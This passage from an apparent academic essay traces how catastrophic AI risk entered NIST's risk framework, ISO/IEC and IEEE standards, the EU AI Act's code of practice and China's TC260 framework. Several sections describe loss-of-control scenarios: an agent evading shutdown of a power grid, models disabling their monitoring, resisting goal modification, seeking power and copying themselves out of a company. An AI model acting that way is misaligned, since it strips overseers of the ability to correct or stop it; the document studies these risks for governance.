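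Present harms also clearly remained in the news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to extract about 47,700 negative effects of AI from English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks were the most common of six categories, and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. The period includes both 2023 statements, but the study does not show what journalists would have written without them.

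In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) gave a philosophical reply that broke the distraction argument into steps. The argument's supporters say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for machines that don't exist. For each supposed effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

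Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. Tobacco and energy executives had usually played down the dangers of their products, so a company that wants to avoid regulation has little reason to advertise a risk of extinction. California's governor had vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk while signing others on present problems such as deepfakes.

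Swoboda and colleagues accepted that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. They also give few examples of legislation. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so people on both sides of this debate have an interest in the outcome. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had likewise denied any need to choose. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and said that governments must "also" confront the threat to human existence.

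Companies can still exploit a sincere warning. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes Anthropic's recent warning seriously but argues that it should not become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories. The Zurich experiments do not refute this objection, because it concerns who gains from the response, not what the public worries about.

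The experiments also tested public concern, not committee agendas. A person can worry about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, but a standards committee has a deadline and a limited number of meetings, so time spent on one clause leaves less for the others. The distraction argument is therefore more plausible for committees than for the public. The guidelines written before 2021 give it little support, though, because their final texts say so little about catastrophe. Minutes and comment records from committees that met after the 2023 statements would be a better test, because they would show whether members spent time on catastrophe that they had previously spent on bias or privacy.

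## Catastrophic risk in voluntary standards: NIST, ISO/IEC and IEEE

In 2023 computing's professional societies looked to remedies such as standards and auditing, whatever their views on extinction risk. That January, four months before the extinction statement, NIST had finished its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that build, use or evaluate AI. People worried about catastrophe had been commenting on it since 2021. NIST published its drafts and the comments, which show where it deleted a passage on catastrophe and where it later added a stronger one.

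### From a prediction to a risk register

Someone writing a risk standard doesn't have to decide whether Bostrom's and Hawking's claims about what very capable machines might do are true, and engineers who disagree completely about superintelligence can still agree to test an off switch. The standard's users identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and severe it is, choose a response (called treatment) and monitor the result.

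But this approach also shifts attention from humanity to the organisation. ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally the objectives of whoever uses the standard. Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade raised this problem in comments on the initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). NIST wanted organisations to add AI to their existing risk management programmes. McClean replied that those programmes are designed to identify dangers to the enterprise, so a company that put AI in its usual risk register would probably ignore harm to people and society.

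In *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its finished framework, NIST also asked organisations to consider possible harm to society, the environment and the planet. An organisation still has to estimate the probability of that harm, which is difficult for an unprecedented catastrophe.

### A power grid and an unknown probability

An electricity company might want an AI agent to run a national grid and send out the bills. Its staff might use a risk matrix, a common tool in which they score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two.

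The staff can identify the danger fairly well. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides each catastrophe into a hazard, an event and a consequence. Here the hazard is an agent that can operate the grid and get around its operators, the event is a failed shutdown, and the consequence is a blackout lasting weeks. The staff can look for ways to interrupt this sequence at each point. Chin observes that most warnings of extinction lack such steps, which would leave a team with little to work with.

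| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends out wrong bills | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| The agent evades shutdown and blacks out the country | 1 | 5 | 5 |

On these scores, the company deals with the bills first. No AI agent has blacked out a country, so the staff chose the lowest likelihood, which in their matrix means anything under one in a thousand a year. The blackout scores 5 anywhere in that range, but its expected cost varies widely. Suppose the blackout would cost $100 billion and the wrong bills cost $50,000 a year. If the chance of a blackout is just under one in a thousand, its expected cost is about $100 million a year. At one in a million, the expected cost is $100,000, still twice that of the bills. At one in a hundred million, it is $1,000, and the bills matter more.

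Testing provides limited assurance that the agent will obey the off switch. If it obeys 3,000 times out of 3,000, the company can be 95 percent confident only that it disobeys less than about once in a thousand attempts. Showing with the same confidence that it disobeys less than once in a million attempts would take about three million tests without a failure. These results would apply to the real grid only if the agent behaved the same way there, and NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in use.

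NIST's usual options for treating a risk are to avoid, mitigate, share, transfer or accept it. A company worth $2 billion can lose no more than that, which is a fiftieth of what the blackout would cost the country. If the company accepts the risk, it does so on behalf of millions of people who have not agreed. Mitigation is more promising. Without knowing the probability of the blackout, the company could limit what the agent may do, install a breaker that the agent can't reach and train staff to run the grid by hand.

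Monitoring works well for a power company's billing because the company can learn from each mistake, but the first blackout could be too late to learn from. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) similarly argued to NIST that adapting as risks emerge is not enough when the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible.

A risk standard can therefore help with an unprecedented harm as long as nobody has to rank that harm. NIST acknowledged part of this difficulty when it wrote that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high or low, and that a risk framework may not yet be usable where people can't decide how much risk to tolerate.

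### How NIST dropped one passage and added another

NIST asked the public in July 2021 what the framework should cover. Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley, asked NIST to include "global catastrophic risks" alongside threats to democracy and human rights. Baum, who had won one of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, asked it to account properly for risks to society.

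NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (December 2021) included much of what people who wanted it to address catastrophic risk had sought. It listed "catastrophic risks to society" among the special challenges of AI, and called for attention to unlikely events with grave consequences and to "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". The phrase about alignment reflected the concern, made famous by Bostrom, that AI might pursue the wrong goals, but it took up only half a sentence and the paper did not explain the reasoning behind it.

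The initial draft of March 2022 did not include the passage, and NIST did not explain why. NIST kept a vaguer remark that some risks might grow in the long term as AI systems evolve. It also wrote that when a risk is unacceptable, the question is whether to build the system at all.

Several groups asked NIST to restore the omitted passage. Schuett and Anderljung (2022) wrote *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. They said that researchers, public figures and policymakers were increasingly worried about catastrophe. Their footnotes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and press reports of warnings that Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates gave in 2014 and 2015.

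The Future of Life Institute also wanted the passage restored, and quoted its own Asilomar principle on "catastrophic or existential risks". It went further than the others by asking NIST to describe a class of unacceptable risks and give clear guidance on when an organisation should stop developing a system. The Berkeley researchers made a similar request about the passage, as did Chaudhari (2022) in *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, a blog post summarising the author's anonymous comment to NIST.

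The U.S. Chamber of Commerce strongly agreed with NIST that organisations should define their own risk thresholds, and NIST did not impose any in later versions.

NIST left the old passage out of its second draft, published in August 2022, but added that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation has reduced the risks enough. The UC Berkeley researchers quoted the new sentence with approval in their *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) and asked NIST to keep it, which NIST did.

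| Version | What NIST wrote about catastrophe | Change from the version before |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, December 2021 | Catastrophic risks and the alignment of advanced AI need attention | |
| Initial draft, March 2022 | Some risks may increase in the long term | Catastrophe and alignment removed |
| Second draft, August 2022 | Stop where "catastrophic risks are present" | New claim, much stronger |
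| Version 1.0, January 2023 | Stop at "unacceptable" levels of risk, such as where "catastrophic risks are present" | Moved and slightly reworded |

The move in the last row was probably ordinary editing. NIST had put the sentence under risk tolerance, and McClean objected that organisations set priorities by measuring risk, not by deciding how much they can tolerate. Version 1.0 moved it to the part on prioritisation. Another small edit may matter more. The second draft allowed work to resume once the organisation had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks, and version 1.0 changed "mitigated" to "managed". NIST counts accepting a risk as one way of managing it, so a determined company could read this as permission to accept the risks and resume work.

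### Why the sentence appeared, and how strong it is

NIST published the sentence three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and nine months before the extinction statement, so the publicity of 2023 can't have caused it. A few specialists who read drafts closely seem to have had more influence than headlines.

The commenters' influence is hard to judge. The Future of Life Institute had asked for guidance on when to stop, and NIST supplied some a few months later. But NIST had already written in the concept paper that studying a system's risks might lead an organisation "to stop development". The commenters' main contribution may have been the word "catastrophic", which NIST had dropped and then used again after they complained. They were also a tiny minority of the more than 240 organisations that NIST counts as contributors to the framework.

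The new sentence departs from the risk matrix because it applies whenever a catastrophic risk is present, whatever the score. This would spare the electricity company from estimating a probability only if it were clear when such a risk is "present". If a chance of one in a hundred million is enough, hardly anyone could run a power grid, with or without AI. If a chance that small doesn't count, the company still has to estimate the probability.

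The word "catastrophic" is also ambiguous. The Berkeley researchers and Schuett and Anderljung both reminded NIST that it already used the term in SP 800-30, its 2012 guide to assessing risks to computer systems. This was a useful precedent because it made the request look routine. However, the guide's examples of a "severe or catastrophic adverse effect" include major financial loss to one organisation. A reader who used this meaning could apply NIST's sentence to a bankruptcy without considering harm to society.

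Industry does not seem to have seen the sentence as a threat. Amazon Web Services complained about "an alarmist tone" in the second draft's passage on how AI can spread bias at great speed and scale. But for the section that told developers to stop when catastrophic risks are present, it proposed only an extra paragraph about sparing low-risk systems unnecessary costs. Companies may have had little to fear from the sentence, since the framework is voluntary and each organisation decides for itself whether a risk is catastrophic.

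NIST never restored the mention of alignment to its discussion of the challenges of managing AI risk. In the sentence telling developers to stop, NIST does not mention that a system might have reasons to resist.

### The Berkeley group's guidance

NIST had said that it wanted guidance people could act on, and that this was hard to provide for catastrophic risks. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues in the Berkeley group (2022) assumed that NIST might not have the resources to write detailed advice on catastrophe, so they drafted passages for it to insert.

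They required their passages to be clear, compatible with existing standards, usable within a company's normal risk management without unreasonable costs, and "measurable or at least documentable". Even if nobody could measure the probability of a catastrophe, an auditor could check that a company had looked for ways it might happen and recorded what it did about them.

The group also adapted the severity scale in SP 800-30, changing "Nation" to "Nation or society as a whole" and adding a list of factors that could lead to catastrophic consequences for society. This dealt with the ambiguity in NIST's sentence, since a company using the revised scale would have to consider losses beyond its own.

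Because of the strict conditions, Barrett and colleagues put off several subjects for later versions of the framework, including how to check that a system's goals match its designer's and how to measure its potential to improve itself repeatedly. These ideas were central to Bostrom's and Good's arguments. People who took them seriously had judged that they were not ready, so nobody at NIST had to remove them from the proposals for version 1.0. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute had likewise softened its open letter before any committee saw it.

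The same small network that was active at the IEEE was also active at NIST. Barrett wrote on a forum for effective altruists that his main focus was NIST's framework and related standards, particularly where they concerned catastrophe, and Barrett (2022) asked readers of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, to comment on the guidance. Richard Mallah, who had co-chaired the IEEE's committee on superintelligence, spoke at a NIST workshop in March 2022 about the benefits of dealing with risks early. Dan Hendrycks worked on the cautious proposal to NIST while he was a doctoral student, and a year later his Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement, a stark warning to the public.

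In February 2023 the group wrote that version 1.0 of the framework helpfully prompts organisations to consider risks to society, but that NIST had mostly treated catastrophic risks as a challenge, without giving detailed guidance on them. Barrett and colleagues still thought a voluntary text could put some pressure on companies, because courts and insurers may expect a careful company to follow it.

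### A profile for generative AI and a new mandate

In October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to write a generative AI companion to the framework. In June 2024 the trade association SIIA (2024) urged NIST to rely on the framework's existing approach to identifying risks. NIST published the companion, called a "profile", in July 2024.

NIST listed twelve risks in the profile. One is that a model might make it easier to obtain or design chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another includes people relying too heavily on AI, which resembles a gradual loss of control. But NIST included only risks for which evidence already existed, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The profile therefore covered deliberate misuse, the simplest of the catastrophic warnings, but not the best-known one, that a very capable machine might pursue the wrong goal.

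Requiring evidence keeps a guide from listing every imaginable danger. But for an unprecedented harm, the rule has much the same effect as a rating in the lowest box of the risk matrix, because it treats a lack of evidence much like a low probability. NIST had warned against that inference in the framework itself.

The Biden administration set up a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. In June 2025, under President Trump, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center became the industry's main government contact for testing AI. It was to develop voluntary standards, assess foreign systems and guard against what the department considered burdensome regulation by other countries. The department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

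The new name dropped "safety", but the mandate still covered some catastrophic risks. Officials reclassified these as threats to national security, which made their inclusion easier to defend in an administration hostile to regulation. The mandate's examples did not include loss of control. The requirement that risks be "demonstrable" is much the same test as in the 2024 profile, so this part of the mandate changed less than the new name suggests.

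A month later, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, but did not mention the sentence about catastrophic risks. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, a revised version was in progress in August 2026. Version 1.0, including its advice to stop, remains current until NIST publishes the revision.

NIST has also begun to write "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can use as a starting point. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) welcomed an outline of one on testing and evaluating AI, and has commented on another about documenting models and their training data. Both drafts could supply the measurements that people assessing catastrophic risk lack, though neither is about that risk.

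### What ISO and IEC leave to the company

ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI, known as SC 42, has published three standards that cover much of the same ground.

| Standard | Purpose | Closest it comes to the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Defines terms | Definitions of AGI, autonomy and controllability |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on managing AI risk | Level of automation as a source of risk |
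| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requirements for a management system | Assessment of effects on individuals and societies |

ISO/IEC 22989 defines AGI as a system that performs a broad range of tasks to a satisfactory level, and notes that people often use the term for something more demanding. Today's leading models would arguably meet the basic definition. The committee treated AGI as a category of system rather than a danger. Its examples of what makes AI trustworthy, which Amazon Web Services quoted to NIST, include reliability, security, safety and usability. Safety is the example closest to catastrophic risk.

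It defines a system as autonomous only if the system can change its own goals or intended use without outside control or oversight. Companies that sell "autonomous" products rarely mean this, but it is close to what people fear when they talk about loss of control. Committee members therefore have the vocabulary to write about the subject if they agree to do so.

ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on risk, adapts ISO 31000 to AI. Amazon Web Services told NIST that NIST's framework was also based on ISO 31000 and covered the same issues, such as fairness, security, privacy and robustness. A company that follows 23894 can put a catastrophe in its risk register, but the standard's lists of objectives and sources of risk don't include extinction or a machine that resists shutdown.

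ISO/IEC 42001 carries more commercial weight than the other two because companies can be certified against it. To qualify, a company must show an auditor that it has assessed and treated its AI risks and considered the consequences for people and societies. The standard does not specify which catastrophes to consider, so one certified company might make loss of control its main concern while another might never discuss it.

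SC 42 came closer to the subject in 2024 with ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on controllability. It covers how a person or another system takes over control from an automated system, and how to test the handover. As with the IEEE's fail-safe standard, engineers can apply it to a machine that malfunctions, but a machine with a reason to keep control is a different problem.

All three standards remain in use, and the committee has worked on an amendment to add generative AI to 22989. There is no clear sign that it has opened a project specifically on frontier AI or catastrophic risk. That would be consistent with its rules, which require supporters of a new project to win a vote of member countries and then write verifiable requirements. The harmonised standards that Europe is preparing differ in that they support a law.

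### The IEEE's safeguards project

An IEEE working group first met on 2 November 2023, three days after Biden's order on AI. Its project, P3395, is a standard for safeguards, controls and preventive techniques for AI models. Marina Cortês, an astrophysicist in Lisbon, chairs the group. Her 2024 paper with Liddle and colleagues, *AI Horizon Scanning*, says the order gave the group "important impetus".

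*AI Horizon Scanning* is the first in a series of white papers meant to inform the standard. Volunteers in the group wrote the paper, which describes the group as the first IEEE working group on AI standards, although the IEEE had started the 7000 series seven years earlier. The paper carries a notice that it represents only these volunteers' views and is not a consensus document.

They worry most about a catastrophe in which one fault sets off others across the connected software that moves goods, money and information. In their worst case, supply chains break down so widely that the structures holding society together are at risk. They cite Vint Cerf, who co-invented the internet's basic protocols and had warned of such cascades. Cerf gave a milder example, in which people are locked out of their bank accounts because the system that confirms their identity has failed.

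Cortês and colleagues' main evidence is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software disabled about 8.5 million computers around the world. They conclude that operators of critical infrastructure should allow no single point of failure, control which programs have special privileges and test updates before releasing them, especially automatic ones.

An inspector could check all three, which makes this version of catastrophe much easier to write standards for than a superintelligence with the wrong goal. Its connection to AI is weaker, however. Cortês and colleagues acknowledge that no AI component caused the CrowdStrike failure, but suggest that it may be related to the rapid spread of new AI models. They offer no evidence for this, and a badly tested update is enough to explain the failure. Their better argument is that relying too heavily on AI components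 and cloud computing could make such failures more common and harder to prevent. Schuett and Anderljung had told NIST in 2022 about a different way failures could spread. Because developers build many applications on the same large model, a flaw in that model, such as poor security, could affect all of them.

The white paper covers AGI near the end, in a short section whose heading includes "The apocalypse" in quotation marks, followed by a section called "Doom thinking". Earlier, Cortês and colleagues complain that it is hard to judge what current models can do amid "hype on one hand, and doomerism on the other". The 2024 volunteers used dramatic language mainly to distance themselves from it, whereas an IEEE committee in 2016 had avoided such language in a whole chapter on superintelligence.

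P3395 still appears to be unfinished. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the project did not legally depend on it, since the IEEE is independent of any government. The IEEE does not appear to have published a standard on AGI either, and its work on AI agents has not yet produced a counterpart to the chapter the IEEE left out in 2019.

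## Catastrophic risk in rules backed by governments: the EU and China

A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 without discussing how it might lose control of an AI system. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and those who sign the EU's code of practice must treat loss of control as one of these risks. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has also included loss of control in an official framework, but as guidance rather than law.

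### How "systemic risk" entered the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI mainly by its uses. The Commission wanted to prohibit some uses as an unacceptable risk and set stringent rules for others (Kutterer, 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*). This approach suits a program that ranks job applicants, but it suits a model like GPT-4 less well because the developer can't know in advance whether a customer will use it to write poems or malware.

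In April 2023, weeks after the pause letter, twelve members of the European Parliament who worked on AI legislation wrote a letter calling on President Biden and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to convene a summit, The Jerusalem Post reported. They mentioned the pause letter and asked for rules on powerful general-purpose AI to complement those on particular uses. In September, von der Leyen repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues point out.

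The phrase did not get into the law's definition. On 7 December 2023, the day before the political agreement, a speaker at a German press briefing by the Science Media Center (2023) expected one set of rules for all large models and a stricter set for models the speaker called, interchangeably, "high impact" or "with systemic risk". The term "systemic risk" was already familiar in Brussels because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess "systemic risks", which come mostly from the platforms' reach.

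The negotiators used both ideas in the final definition. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Legislators worried about machines that resist shutdown and legislators worried about election disinformation could both vote for this definition, though they would later disagree about what it meant.

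The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would take almost four months to do that many. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Legislators left the naming of the risks largely to a code of practice.

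### Four versions of a list

Nearly 1,000 participants helped draft the code, but independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, chaired one of the three groups on safety and security. Marietje Schaake chaired another. As a member of the European Parliament in 2016, she had proposed deleting the recital about the survival of the species. A vice-chair of her group, Markus Anderljung, had urged NIST to restore its passage on catastrophic risks.

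| Version | Risks on the main list | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | On the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons, "loss of human oversight", manipulation, illegal discrimination | On the main list, but only if illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Optional |
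| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example that companies must consider |

"Weapons" here means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The six risks in the first row come from DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*.

The first draft drew complaints that it was too speculative. Hugging Face, which runs the leading platform for sharing AI models, called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model" in its post *EU AI Act* (2024). It also considered AI-assisted weapons a remote concern. The company suspected that the drafters had picked risks already covered by several large developers' safety policies because those developers would accept them more readily. It wanted more attention to harm from careless deployment on a huge scale, such as a global outage caused by faulty AI-written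 code. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, similarly objected in its comments to a focus on "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" at the expense of documented harm to people's rights.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept loss of control as a risk but renamed it and merged automated AI research into it, on the grounds that such research could lead to unpredictable models. The chairs also published the considerations behind their choices: whether a risk could spread fast or be impossible to reverse, whether major international documents recognised it, whether a developer could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to assess parts of it.

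Those last two questions help to explain why attention shifted from fairness to catastrophic risk. Ethics guidelines written before 2021 nearly always covered fairness and hardly ever catastrophe, which Hagendorff attributed to the tools engineers had. By 2024, the leading developers had tests for knowledge of weapons, hacking skill and autonomous behaviour. Chin notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, listed these three as its area of consensus. Discrimination depends heavily on what a customer does with a model, which is hard for the developer to test in advance. The same preference for measurable risks may therefore have raised the priority of fairness in 2019 and lowered it in 2025.

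In the third draft, the chairs made discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and many other risks optional, and required measurable risk levels only for the four risks on the main list. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, understood the legal reasoning to be that these harms do not come specifically from the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. They also reported that a participant at a workshop for civil society groups had given a commercial reason, the need to reduce demands on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

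Rights groups protested in dozens of pages of comment, as expected, but the people who had negotiated the law also wrote to the Commission, arguing that they had never meant to make the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary. One signatory was Axel Voss, who in 2016 had proposed cutting human survival from Parliament's recital. A separate letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), objected to the downgrading of risks to children. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called the draft an international outlier because the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review that Bengio edited, treats privacy and environmental damage as systemic risks.

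The chairs had a good case on the literal wording of the Act, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Even quite weak models can discriminate. But the negotiators could point to recital 110, which gives harmful bias and threats to privacy as examples of systemic risk. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the negotiators took nearly all of that recital from a code of conduct agreed by the G7 in the Hiroshima process. The definition and the recital are hard to reconcile, and a code of practice was a poor place to settle the matter.

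Companies pressed in the other direction. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, write that industry, backed by the US administration, strongly opposed strict measures on copyright and risk and repeatedly threatened not to sign. They also cite a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had privileged access to meetings and workshops. This pressure could explain why the optional list grew, but not why loss of control stayed off it, unless companies minded that risk less because they were already testing for it.

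The final text of 10 July 2025 gave the critics part of what they wanted. Companies must now consider the weaker list, which includes major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and concentration of power, and work out which of these risks are systemic for their model. But the four "specified" risks apply to every signatory automatically, while any other risk applies only if the company's own analysis finds it systemic, and the company may then use a looser test of what is acceptable. Torchio and Goodger welcomed the change but overstated it when they wrote that the code no longer distinguishes between systemic risks.

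### A reason to resist shutdown

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources, including misalignment with human intent, deception, self-improvement, "resistance to goal modification" and "power-seeking behaviour".

This is Omohundro and Bostrom's argument in regulatory language. The IEEE, the EU's expert group and NIST had all left it out of their final texts. Under the coding scheme for drafts, the chairs of the code kept the mechanism and moved it to a document with far more force. The scale counts as reworded because a systemic risk needs only a "significant impact" and the definition does not mention extinction.

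The social amplification framework predicts that a committee's rules will influence what it passes on. A volunteer committee might leave out systemic risks, but under the Act the code should identify their type and nature, so its drafters could not omit the subject. The Commission also put Bengio in charge of one of the groups, however, so the outcome can't show whether the rules or the people mattered more.

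### What a signatory has to do

Imagine a company that is about to release a model able to write software without supervision. If it has signed the code, its main duties are these:

1. It writes a safety and security framework. For each of the four specified risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. For loss of control, a tier might be "can switch off its own monitoring software in a test". The company says which safeguards each tier calls for, and estimates when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.
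2. It identifies the model's risks, starting with the four, and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
3. It analyses each risk. It tests the model, gathers outside evidence and estimates how probable and severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or simply a word such as "moderate".
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.
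5. It protects the model from theft. The outside attackers it must plan for include a team of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The code's definition of "insider threats" covers disgruntled employees and also AI models, which might copy themselves out of the company.
6. It sends a report to the Commission's AI Office before release, justifying its decision and giving at least five random samples from each relevant test.
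7. After release, it goes on monitoring the model, reports serious incidents and gives independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can skip this access for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed as safe.

The first step eases the problem of unknown probabilities, which make an ordinary risk matrix unusable. Nobody knows how likely an AI takeover is, but a company can test whether its model can disable a monitor. The company still has to decide where to set the tiers and how much risk to accept, much as it would under NIST's framework, but here it must defend those decisions to a regulator.

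Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues describe a "presumption of compliance" for companies that follow the code, but Samwald and colleagues state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that refuses to sign the code has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

By September 2025, according to Torchio and Goodger, most Western providers of general-purpose models had backed the code or said they would sign, and only one of the largest companies, Meta, had refused. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is consistent with what Musk had been saying since 2014.

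### The slower committee

JTC 21, the European committee that writes the Act's harmonised standards, deals with high-risk uses. Torchio and Goodger expected the work to take up to three years. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the first came out in July 2026.

In May 2025, a press report suggested that the Commission might pause the whole Act. Torchio and Goodger write that the Commission had considered a pause only in case the technical standards ran into trouble. A year later, legislators postponed parts of the law.

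Nothing in JTC 21's main programme deals with models that have an incentive to escape control. The programme can address catastrophic risk only when it arises from a particular use of AI. If an electricity company lets an AI agent run a national grid, for example, the agent may count as a high-risk system because the grid is critical infrastructure. A standard on human oversight could then require that staff be able to stop it. That standard would apply to the system controlling the grid, while the model's developer would address, under the code, whether the underlying model tends to evade its overseers.

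The chairs of the code went from a first draft to a final text in eight months. They could work this quickly partly because they needed neither a vote of member countries nor a formal consensus. Torchio and Goodger point out that EU legislation regulates how standards are made but not how codes of practice are, which leaves much to the Commission's discretion. They report that experts in the working groups complained of a sharp drop in transparency from around the third draft. A formal standards process would have entitled critics of that draft to a reply to each comment, but it might not have produced a list by 2025.

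### China's framework

On 9 September 2024, TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*. The framework's stated purpose is to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals that President Xi Jinping announced in 2023.

As Chin describes it, the committee divided the dangers into two classes. "Inherent" risks come from models, data and AI systems themselves. Application risks concern cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking ("cognitive" risks) and ethics. The second class includes both of the main catastrophic warnings. One is that AI could help people without expertise make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The other is that a future AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The committee listed this last warning under ethics, among several more ordinary concerns, but it is blunter than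 anything in the EU code, which does not mention self-awareness.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and made loss of control more prominent. China Daily reported that the new version added a governance principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. In a commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website, Wang wrote that the framework guards national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, though the commentary is not part of the framework's requirements.

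The national standards that took effect in autumn 2025 dealt with much more practical matters. A mandatory standard covers the labelling of AI-generated content, and voluntary ones cover the security of generative AI services, training data and data labelling. Officials can check a label or inspect a dataset. The warning about AI seizing control remained in the framework, which doesn't require anyone to pass a test for that risk.

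### Borrowed words or domestic policy?

The dangers on the Chinese list include self-copying, gathering resources and seeking power, which all come from the English-language literature on AI risk. TC260's experts had probably read some of that literature. China also joined Western governments in signing the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned of catastrophic harm from advanced AI.

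They had domestic reasons too. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes the framework largely to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In this account, the regulator scheduled the first release for its annual cybersecurity week, and uses TC260 and regular updates to the framework to keep its influence over AI policy as other bodies enter the field. Wang's order of priorities, which puts national security and stability ahead of the survival of humanity, also fits Chinese policy.

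The vocabulary probably came mostly from an international debate, and officials probably adopted it because it served aims they already had. This is an inference from the final texts. The EU published each draft of its code and critics responded in public, but the record for China's framework has no comparable series of drafts to show who proposed or opposed the passage on loss of control.

| | EU code of practice | China's framework |
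|---|---|---|
| Written by | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | TC260, working with the internet regulator |
| Loss of control | One of four risks that every signatory must assess | A named risk, and from 2025 part of a governing principle |
| Extreme misuse | Weapons and large-scale cyberattacks | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| What a company must show | Tests, safeguards and a report before release | Nothing under the framework itself |
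| Legal backing | The AI Act, with fines | None of its own; separate laws and standards apply |

The EU and Chinese texts are more alike in how they describe the danger than in how they address it. A company could accept the entire Chinese framework without ever testing for loss of control. But this comparison makes the EU look slightly better than it should, because Chinese regulators have other powers over AI companies and can use them without citing the framework.

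### Objections and replies

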